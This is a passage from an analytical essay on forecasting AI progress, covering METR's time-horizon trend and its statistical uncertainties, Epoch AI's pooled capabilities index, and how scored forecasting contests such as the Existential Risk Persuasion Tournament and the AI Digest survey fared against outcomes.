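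The paper's original date of 2030 for a one-month horizon (167 hours) now looks late. Going from 40 hours in November 2026 to 167 hours takes just over two doublings. Even if growth slowed to the old rate of seven months per doubling, models would reach 167 hours in early 2028.

### Saturation

For much of 2026, METR could not measure precisely how far the frontier had moved. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the graph in May, it estimated the horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. If the horizon doubles every four months, that interval covers almost 11 months of progress.

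Such an interval is too wide to test a forecast made six months earlier. Starting from five hours in November 2025, the time horizon would reach 9 hours by May if it doubled every seven months, 14 hours if it doubled every four months, and 16 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. All three figures are inside the interval. The measurements became less precise when forecasters needed them to check whether the faster pace had continued.

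The estimates become imprecise because there are hardly any tasks near the length at which the curve crosses 50% success. If a model solves most of the long tasks, its failures on a few of them largely determine where the curve crosses. Adding more long tasks narrows the interval. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate in the original suite to 2.3 times in the larger suite of version 1.1.

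In June, METR ran a prerelease test of Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to establish an upper limit on the model's ability. The tasks were too easy to provide one (METR, 2026). METR judged the results consistent with roughly the expected advance, and a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported that view. But tasks this easy for the model cannot rule out an advance well above the trend.

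Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, and METR had known for months that it needed them. In the forum discussion *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one commenter estimates that measuring how long humans take on the tasks has required several researcher-years so far, even though the set is still incomplete.

### Modeling choices

As the suite saturated, the choice of statistical method began to matter more. METR examined this in its March 2026 note on modeling, mainly using Opus 4.6, then the model closest to saturating the suite.

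The logistic curve assigns almost zero probability to a strong model failing a very easy task, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve and make it cross 50% at a longer task length. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, including those it had failed. Its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

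The mistake METR corrected in March worked the same way. METR's software had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve too flat and so lengthened the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizon | Equivalent in progress at four-month doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower | Up to 2.5 months |
| Private tasks only (Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | 3 months |
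| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower | 0.6 to 0.9 months |
| Correction for errors in human times | About 30% lower, but possibly 0–60% | About 2 months |

Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over 7, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from the five RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on several of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also did well on other tasks of the same kind. METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can change a model's estimated horizon.

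Almost all the alternatives lower the horizons of recent models. Their effects overlap, so they cannot simply be added. Each amounts to three months of progress or less, except perhaps the correction for errors in human times. Most of the resulting estimates stay within METR's wide intervals. METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis.

The selection also leaves the measurement open to manipulation. shash42 (2025) pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered for frontier models in 2025. Their topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. One reply was that the exponential trend is based on six years of models and supported by similar trends in other datasets. This defends the long-run rate well, but is a weaker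 defense of the faster recent rate, which depends on the models that developers could have trained this way.

### Human times and unrealistic tasks

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark's design is not good enough to justify how heavily people rely on it. Two of the main objections are that METR guessed how long many of its tasks take humans and that the tasks are unlike real work.

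In its January note, METR concedes much of this but defends the trend. Adding random errors to the human times hardly changed the results, and because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, even errors that grow with length should have little effect on the long-run doubling time. The note also includes a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longest tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in their estimated times could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

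A rough calculation shows that both points are right. Suppose overestimated task lengths had doubled the estimate of Opus 4.5's horizon, so that the true value was 2 hours 40 minutes instead of 5 hours 20. The doubling time since GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds, would then be 6.6 months instead of 6.1. The doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released only nine months before Opus 4.5, would be 6.4 months instead of 3.7. The error barely changes the long-run doubling time but removes most of the recent acceleration.

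Time horizons also depend on whose times are used to measure the tasks. METR uses contractors, who know as little about a project as a new employee would. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* describes a small experiment in which Kwa and colleagues used real issues from one of METR's own software projects. The models' results matched the time-horizon findings when the researchers used the contractors' times, but the contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than the project's maintainers. Measured against the maintainers, the models' horizons would be 5 to 18 times shorter. If that factor stays constant, the doubling time does not change, but every forecast date moves 9 to 17 months later, assuming horizons double every four months. If experience helps more on long projects than on short fixes, progress measured against experts is also slower.

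METR's supporters often answer such objections by pointing to other benchmarks. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. In a reply to critics published by Transformer, Witkin argues that these datasets don't independently confirm the trend, because many of them also use guessed times and unrealistic tasks and so could share the same errors.

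*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) is the most direct test of the human times. It repeated METR's analysis but treated each human time as an uncertain estimate. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to almost five months of progress if horizons double every four months.

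ErnestScribbler also included people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But someone who gives up on a task after six hours would probably have needed longer to finish it, so leaving out the failure makes the task look too short. Counting failures raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Since this correction raises horizons and most of METR's alternative analyses lower them, it is not clear that the published figures are too high overall.

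ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, because only METR has the data. If METR did this, an average professional would need more time for the long tasks than METR estimated, and models would be improving faster than METR's graph shows.

### Exponential growth and its rivals

Even if time horizons were measured perfectly, a forecaster would need to know what kind of curve they follow. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to the results from version 1.1. One was a straight line on a logarithmic scale, meaning exponential growth. Two others, a quadratic and a power law, could bend upwards, and the fourth leveled off at a ceiling. All four fitted the data about equally well.

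The quadratic soon rises above the straight line, reaching a one-month horizon about ten months earlier and a 125-year horizon about two and a half years earlier.

| Curve | Average date for a 125-year horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
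| Leveling off | Almost never | |

A METR researcher replied that data from earlier models, back to GPT-2, would rule out some of these curves and probably favor the straight line or a power law that bends only slightly. Moss then added the older data, and the four curves still fit about equally well. None of these smooth curves captures a visible bend in the combined data around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Moss doubts that models from before the bend are much use for forecasting.

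The disagreement has little effect on forecasts for the next year or so, because the curves will have had little time to separate, but it greatly affects forecasts for the early 2030s. METR's January note gives an example from the AI Futures Project's model, where changing one assumption about how sharply growth bends upwards can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

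Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time at a typical one-hour task, 99% at an easy one and 20% at a hard one. If the three kinds of task are equally common, its success rate on a random one-hour task is 66%. Moss claimed that METR had calculated the horizon for a typical task, but that users need the horizon for a random one.

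METR's staff replied that their curve already includes every task at each length, easy or hard, so it comes close to the random-task figure. Moss accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong. A statistician who works with METR had also modeled the random-task horizon and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, rather than a tenth as long. One likely reason for the gap is that Moss treated guessed human times as exact. Errors in the guesses look like real differences in difficulty and make long tasks seem less predictable than they are.

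### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's logistic curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere rises by roughly the same amount with each doubling.

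They tested their method on unseen tasks by dividing the 79 task families into five groups, fitting the curve to four of them and predicting the models' success on the fifth. Their predictions scored better than those from METR's type of curve on all twelve versions of the proper scoring rules they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. The new horizon estimates for some of these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were nearly the same.

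Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, even though a small gain in ability is enough to cross the flat stretch. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. The graph may therefore track ability on these tasks well even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

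The problem for forecasters is that no task in version 1.1 takes longer than 30 hours, and another flat or steep stretch of the graph could begin beyond that point. If week-long and month-long tasks turn out to be about equally hard for AI, horizons will rise sharply without much change in ability. The trend could also slow while models keep improving at the same rate, if longer projects bring new kinds of difficulty.

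Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, takes the argument further and denies that any measure of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. On this view, the straightness of METR's line doesn't show whether ability itself is growing exponentially. The objection affects what people infer from forecasts of the time horizon, but not the forecasts themselves, which METR can score against later measurements.

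### Work that needs judgment

Nearly all the evidence for the trend comes from tasks that a program can check. Developers can use such tasks for reinforcement learning, so models may improve faster on them than on other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to check.

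METR's November 2026 update tested models' judgment directly. Newsroom America reports that the models failed to design useful AI evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results. They are weak evidence about the pace of improvement, since METR has no comparable data for earlier years. Models could be improving at judgment just as quickly from a lower starting point, or hardly at all.

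*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80% reliability with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. The horizons implied by METR's trend were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If that factor stayed constant and horizons doubled every four months, models would reach a given horizon on OpenAI's own work about 20 months later than on METR's tasks.

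Naam finds that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, the horizon inside OpenAI rose much more slowly than the trend predicted. Four months is a short period, and Naam estimated the models' METR horizons from an index of other benchmarks instead of measuring them directly. But if the gap keeps growing, METR's doubling time is too short for forecasts of real research work, even if it remains accurate for METR's tasks.

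## Pooling many benchmarks into one index

METR has to add longer tasks to its suite whenever models outgrow it. Another way to get a long record is to combine existing short-lived benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, presents a method for doing this. Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results appear.

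### Ability, difficulty and slope

The method borrows from item response theory, which education researchers use to compare students who took different exams. Each AI model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = S(α(C − D))

S is the logistic function, so a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, but about 35 on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning problems. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability better, but models also approach its maximum score sooner.

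A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Like METR's curve, the equation contains neither dates nor compute, so it does not build in a trend.

The scale needs a fixed zero, because adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. It also needs a unit. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit on the paper's scale is about 24 index points.

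### How overlap joins two tests

Suppose system A took only an old test, system C took only a new one, and system B took both. The scores are invented.

| System | Old test | New test | Ability if both slopes are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2023) | 27% | – | −1 |
| B (2024) | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| C (2025) | – | 73% | 5 |

Suppose the old test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A's score of 27% has log-odds of −1, so A's ability is −1, and B's 88% gives B an ability of 2. If the new test also has a slope of 1, B's 12% puts its difficulty 2 units above B's ability, at 4. C's 73% puts C's ability 1 unit above that difficulty, at 5. C is therefore 6 units ahead of A, although they never took the same test.

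But four scores cannot determine five unknowns: three abilities plus the new test's difficulty and slope. If the slope is α, C's ability is 2 + 3/α, which is 5 for a slope of 1, 3.5 for a slope of 2 and 8 for a slope of 0.5. Each of these combinations fits all four scores exactly. A second system scored on both tests would determine the slope. For example, if a system with an ability of 3 scored 27% on the new test, one more unit of ability would raise the log-odds by one, so the slope would be 1.

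The shared scores also have to be accurate, especially near the ends of the scale. A score of 97% on the old test would put B's ability at 3.5, and a score of 99% would put it at 4.6. The estimates of the new test's difficulty and C's ability would also shift by 1.1 units. To limit such errors, Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet done well on them.

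### The forecast for October 2028

Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the line for three years gives an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028, or roughly 192 on the index.

To give this number a meaning, they converted ability into METR's time horizon. They fitted the conversion to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks typically explained 62%. The formula is

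time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

The resulting forecast is a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula gives 17 weeks only if a week has 168 hours. In 40-hour working weeks, the forecast is about 71 weeks, with an interval from 11 to 126. To reach that horizon from the roughly 40 hours METR reported in November 2026, models would have to double their horizon every 3.7 months, almost exactly METR's latest estimate of the doubling time.

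The interval leaves out some large uncertainties. The main analysis uses only data from 2023 onwards. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 older scores, the pace fell to 0.42 units a year and the forecast fell to about 3.8 units, a drop of more than a year's progress. The forecast also assumes that compute keeps growing. With compute held constant, they estimate that better algorithms would add around 0.3 units a year, but the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 because it is based on three families of Llama models.

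They also ran a backtest with a cutoff in autumn 2024, which they chose as the worst possible moment. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A straight line through earlier models slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Later figures suggest a larger miss. Epoch AI has since fitted a separate line to the non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. That line gives an index of 138 when extended to August 2025, while GPT-5 scored 150. At the pace of the reasoning models, that 12-point gap is about ten months of progress.

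### The first year of results

The three-year forecast can now be compared with results from its first year. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* scores GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026. Globaia, a website that charts the index, scores Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November. The table converts the paper's forecast into index points and adds the trend Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models with data from 1 September.

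| Date | Ho and colleagues | Epoch AI's trend and 90% interval | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2026 | 165 | 166 (162–171) | 166 |
| Mid-November 2026 | 167 | 168 (164–174) | 174 |

Both lines were almost exactly right in September. In November the frontier was six or seven points above them, equivalent to five or six months of progress and at the very top of Epoch AI's interval. Some of that gap may come from a change in the index's scale. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index switched to a new statistical model on 4 November. GPT-4's score was 126 in the September data and is 122 on Globaia's chart, even though the two reference models kept their scores of 130 and 150.

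Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds results. This keeps old and new models on one scale, but a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Globaia used to chart a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but dropped it because the company had rescored only the newest models for the latest version.

### Looking for a change of pace

A pooled index could show whether AI progress is speeding up, for example because AI has begun to automate AI research. Ho and colleagues fit a line with one bend to the frontier and count a speed-up as detected if the slope at least doubles after the bend. They tested this on simulated data in which the pace of progress doubled in 2027. With a moderate amount of noise, the method needed two to three months of data to detect the change when the speed-up applied to all models. Noise in the scores had the largest effect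 on detection time. Increasing it eightfold made detection take about four times as long, while a fourfold speed-up was only slightly easier to detect than a twofold one.

The method also raises many false alarms. In simulations with no speed-up, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. At the average rate, an alarm should raise a 20% estimate of the chance that progress has sped up to only 40%, even if the method never misses a real speed-up. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

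On the real data, the method found that the pace rose in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95, which is just short of the paper's threshold. The paper came out in 2025, so this result does not test whether the method can detect a speed-up within three months of its start.

April 2024 is also five months before the first reasoning models, which Epoch AI considers roughly matching timing. The early date may result from fitting a line that can change slope but cannot jump. In Epoch AI's September analysis, the line for reasoning models starts almost five points above the line for other models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older pace. Traced backwards, the two lines cross in February 2024, so a continuous line would have to bend around then to fit both. GPT-4's long lead has a similar effect because it flattened the trend before 2024. No model in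 the index beat GPT-4 for almost a year after March 2023, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record run.

In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight curves by how well each predicted later results from earlier ones, mainly up to six months ahead. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best on the index, on METR's time horizons and on a set of mathematics tests. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the other. On WeirdML, a single line did best. This may be because WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. It could also be because there was only a year of earlier data in which to find a change.

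Several curves that keep accelerating predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate. The evidence that progress sped up in 2024 is much stronger than the evidence about whether it is still accelerating. The two lines also can't be used to predict the next change. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have fitted the second line, because there were no reasoning models yet.

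### One ability or several

The index gives each model a single ability score, although models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on programming problems and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models beat their predicted scores on GeoBench. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for some fields. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167 despite a lower overall score (Epoch AI). At 14 points a year, the gap between Astra's two scores is about five months of progress.

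*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tests whether one number is enough to summarize a model's performance across benchmarks. It uses scores on twelve benchmarks, as of 6 July 2026, from Artificial Analysis, which runs every model under the same conditions. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or require many steps with tools. Only 96 entries had scores on all twelve, and some of these were the same model at different reasoning settings. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in advance.

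Zhu first used factor analysis, a method of finding hidden abilities, called factors, that would explain why scores rise and fall together. Zhu counted a factor only if it accounted for more variation than a factor found in random data of the same size. With each of the twelve benchmarks contributing one unit of variation, the first factor accounted for 9.5 units, far above the random level of 1.8. The second accounted for 0.9, below its random level of 1.6. By this test, the benchmarks measure one ability, and the four work benchmarks do not form a factor of their own. Removing the effect of release dates did not change that result.

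In the second test, Zhu hid one of the four work benchmarks at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, first using their average and then using three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear for the four work benchmarks together and for three of them individually. Using three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks on average.

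The tests give different results because they set different thresholds. With only 96 entries, random data produce fairly large factors, so a real but weak second ability does not stand out, though it can still improve predictions slightly and consistently. Three factors predicted best with linear methods, which had the smallest errors, but not with methods based on decision trees.

Zhu's results mostly support using a single index to forecast the general frontier, because one number captures most of the differences between models. Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor, since newer models outscore older ones on most tests. The results give less support to using the index to forecast one benchmark or one kind of work. They also concern models that had already taken eleven other tests. Forecasting next year's models with three factors would require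 estimating three trends from the same few frontier releases.

### The choice of benchmarks

An index depends on which tests it includes. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can choose which scores to publish and can train their models for popular tests. To counter selective reporting, it runs many tests itself and uses independent leaderboards that publish both good and bad results. Training for the tests remains a problem, and Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do it more.

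Ho and colleagues looked for signs of both problems by comparing recent benchmarks that developers report with recent ones they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, a difference equal to less than three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. When they repeatedly dropped some benchmarks at random, the estimated pace of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the trials.

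These checks cannot detect a bias that runs through the whole collection of benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues say the collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. There is also no natural way to weight the benchmarks. A benchmark split into two similar halves would count almost twice. METR's time horizon is itself one of the 59 benchmarks, so the index and METR's trend are not fully independent evidence.

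### A scale without a natural unit

Lewis argues that the assumed curve, rather than the data, determines the size of each step on the index. On the logistic curve, going from 50% to 88% takes twice as much ability as going from 27% to 50%. If scores instead rose in a straight line with ability, it would take 1.7 times as much. Ho and colleagues tried such a line, cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores equally well. Lewis agrees that this choice would hardly change the broad trend.

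Lewis's more serious objection is that the method assumes benchmarks' curves differ only in position and steepness. Researchers design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If scores on newer benchmarks rise with ability in a different way from scores on older ones, steady progress can look like acceleration. METR's tasks might have the same problem, so Lewis thinks the acceleration that both measures show in 2024 could be a shared error, but does not show that it is. Refitting the index using only benchmarks older than the models they score would be a partial test.

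Epoch AI agrees that a score means nothing by itself and says only that scores can be used to compare models. It adds that other quantities need not rise in proportion to the index. When it launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, and at that rate linear growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. People's impressions are not a reliable measure of progress either. The paper estimates that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.0, yet many people found the step to GPT-5 less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made GPT-5 seem a smaller advance, but they warn that their estimate for GPT-3 is based on little data.

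A high score doesn't guarantee success at a particular job either. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. The six included the two models at the top of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

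## Forecasting contests that have been scored

A trend line leaves out what people know about new training methods, companies' plans or the oddities of a particular test. Forecasting contests record such judgments as dated probabilities, which the organizers can score later. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on four AI benchmarks. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions, predicted the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

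| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to mislead the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. Within a year it rose about four times as far in log-odds as the forecasters expected, nearly reaching the 52% they had predicted for 2025.

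The MATH record came from Minerva, a model that appeared on the day the question closed. If it had appeared a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high. Even so, the forecasters had badly misjudged how soon such a model would arrive. Because the prizes were only about $20 per person for each question and year, Steinhardt also paid a group of forecasters with a strong track record to predict the MATH score for 2026. That group had put the chance of a score above 50% by then at only about one in four.

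Some forecasters did better in the second year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published personal forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the results for both MATH and MMLU fell near the middle of the predicted range. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU, where GPT-4 set the record. One Hypermind entrant commented that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months. People who had the information that would have corrected the forecast were not free to use it.

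### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger contest on threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 89 of the 169 participants were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and argument, and had incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

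By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. QuALITY is a reading test with long passages. The last question was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

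| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Rapid improvement in language models led to all four outcomes, so the evidence that the experts understood AI better is closer to what a single question would provide. If the questions were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence.

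The superforecasters' forecasts had been even lower in the first stage, when they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. Steinhardt points out that they had failed to predict Minerva, which had scored 50% by the time that stage ended, while the experts may simply have heard about it in time. By October the superforecasters had raised their forecasts, though not by enough. One participant cited the first results of Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

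### Why the two groups were equally accurate overall

Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is about the third percentile.

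AI benchmarks made up only a small part of the 38 questions, and the superforecasters did better than the experts on some of the others. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air that year was 0.60 million tonnes, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. The superforecasters expected technology to change less than the experts did, both in these cases and on the AI benchmarks, which made their forecasts more accurate for climate technology but less accurate for AI.

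Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly, which favors both rules. If an event has a 2% chance and does not occur, a forecast of 0% gets a perfect Brier score, and a careful forecast of 2% does slightly worse. Predicting no change would have failed badly on MATH or MMLU, but there were too few such questions to affect the overall result much. The finding therefore depends on the mix of questions and does not mean that judgment is useless when a technology is moving fast.

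### What combining forecasts can and cannot do

The medians of the participants' forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that they also did better than the rule of no change, though not better than the trend. An identity for the average forecast shows where such gains come from:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

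Suppose three people give an event chances of 10%, 30% and 50%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.81, 0.49 and 0.25, which average 0.517. Their average forecast is 30%, which scores 0.49. The difference of 0.027 is the variance of the three forecasts, so the more people disagree, the more averaging improves on a typical member of the group. No such exact formula holds for medians, but they work similarly and are less sensitive to a few extreme answers.

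Averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. In the example, all three forecasters gave a chance of 50% or less to an event that happened, so their average is also far from 100%. The formula for correlated benchmarks also applies to forecasters whose errors are correlated. If the correlation between each pair is 0.5, 100 forecasters are only about as good as two independent ones. Most participants in 2022 underestimated AI, so a larger crowd of the same kind would have produced a more precise median with the same error.

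Adding weaker forecasters can also make a combined forecast worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between AI forecasting systems and professional forecasters. A team of the ten best systems almost matched the professionals. A team of all 274 systems scored about 12 points worse per question.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The tournament was partly meant to test whether the people who were best at short-run questions had different views on the danger of human extinction. They did not, and the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

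This result could arise because the participants differed little in skill or because 38 questions measured their skill too imprecisely. If k is the share of the variance in measured accuracy that comes from skill rather than luck, a true correlation of r will appear as r√k on average. With k at 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation distinguishable from zero in a sample of 169 people. A modest link between skill and beliefs about risk could therefore have gone undetected.

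Even a precise measure of short-run accuracy might not settle the argument. Two people can agree on next year's MATH score and disagree about whether high scores will lead to dangerous systems, whether governments will respond or whether the systems will be controllable. Their short-run forecasts would then be equally accurate and provide no evidence about which of them is right. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030 and bear more directly on the dispute. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a probability of 1% and experts 9%.

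### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The next contest, a survey by AI Digest, ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 participants. According to AI Digest, they came through its Twitter account, mailing list and networks, including the followers of well-known AI researchers who had shared their own forecasts. Epoch AI describes the respondents as fairly junior. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

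The combined forecast for each question is the median of the respondents' medians, according to AI Futures Project, which collaborated on the survey. The table compares these forecasts with the outcomes. For the last column, scores are assumed to rise steadily over the year, in log-odds for percentages and in ordinary units for RE-Bench.

| Benchmark | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Progress compared with forecast |
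|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Less than a month ahead |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 5 months behind |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 6 months ahead |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 3 months ahead |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | Less than a month ahead |

The combined forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result, but few respondents' reasoning led to that figure. It came from mixing answers given before and after OpenAI announced o3, which happened while the survey was open. OpenAI reported a score of about 24%, up from the previous best of 2%. Before the announcement, the median forecast was about 30 points too low, and o3 exceeded it a year early. After the announcement, the median was about 10 points too high. If the survey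 had opened two weeks later, the combined forecast would have been worse.

The starting figure for FrontierMath was uncertain too. The 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, and the best score Epoch AI measured for o3 was 18.7%. Epoch AI's analyst had expected a result well above 50%, because about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. But these levels poorly predicted which problems models could solve, partly because models could sometimes guess an answer through an informal argument.

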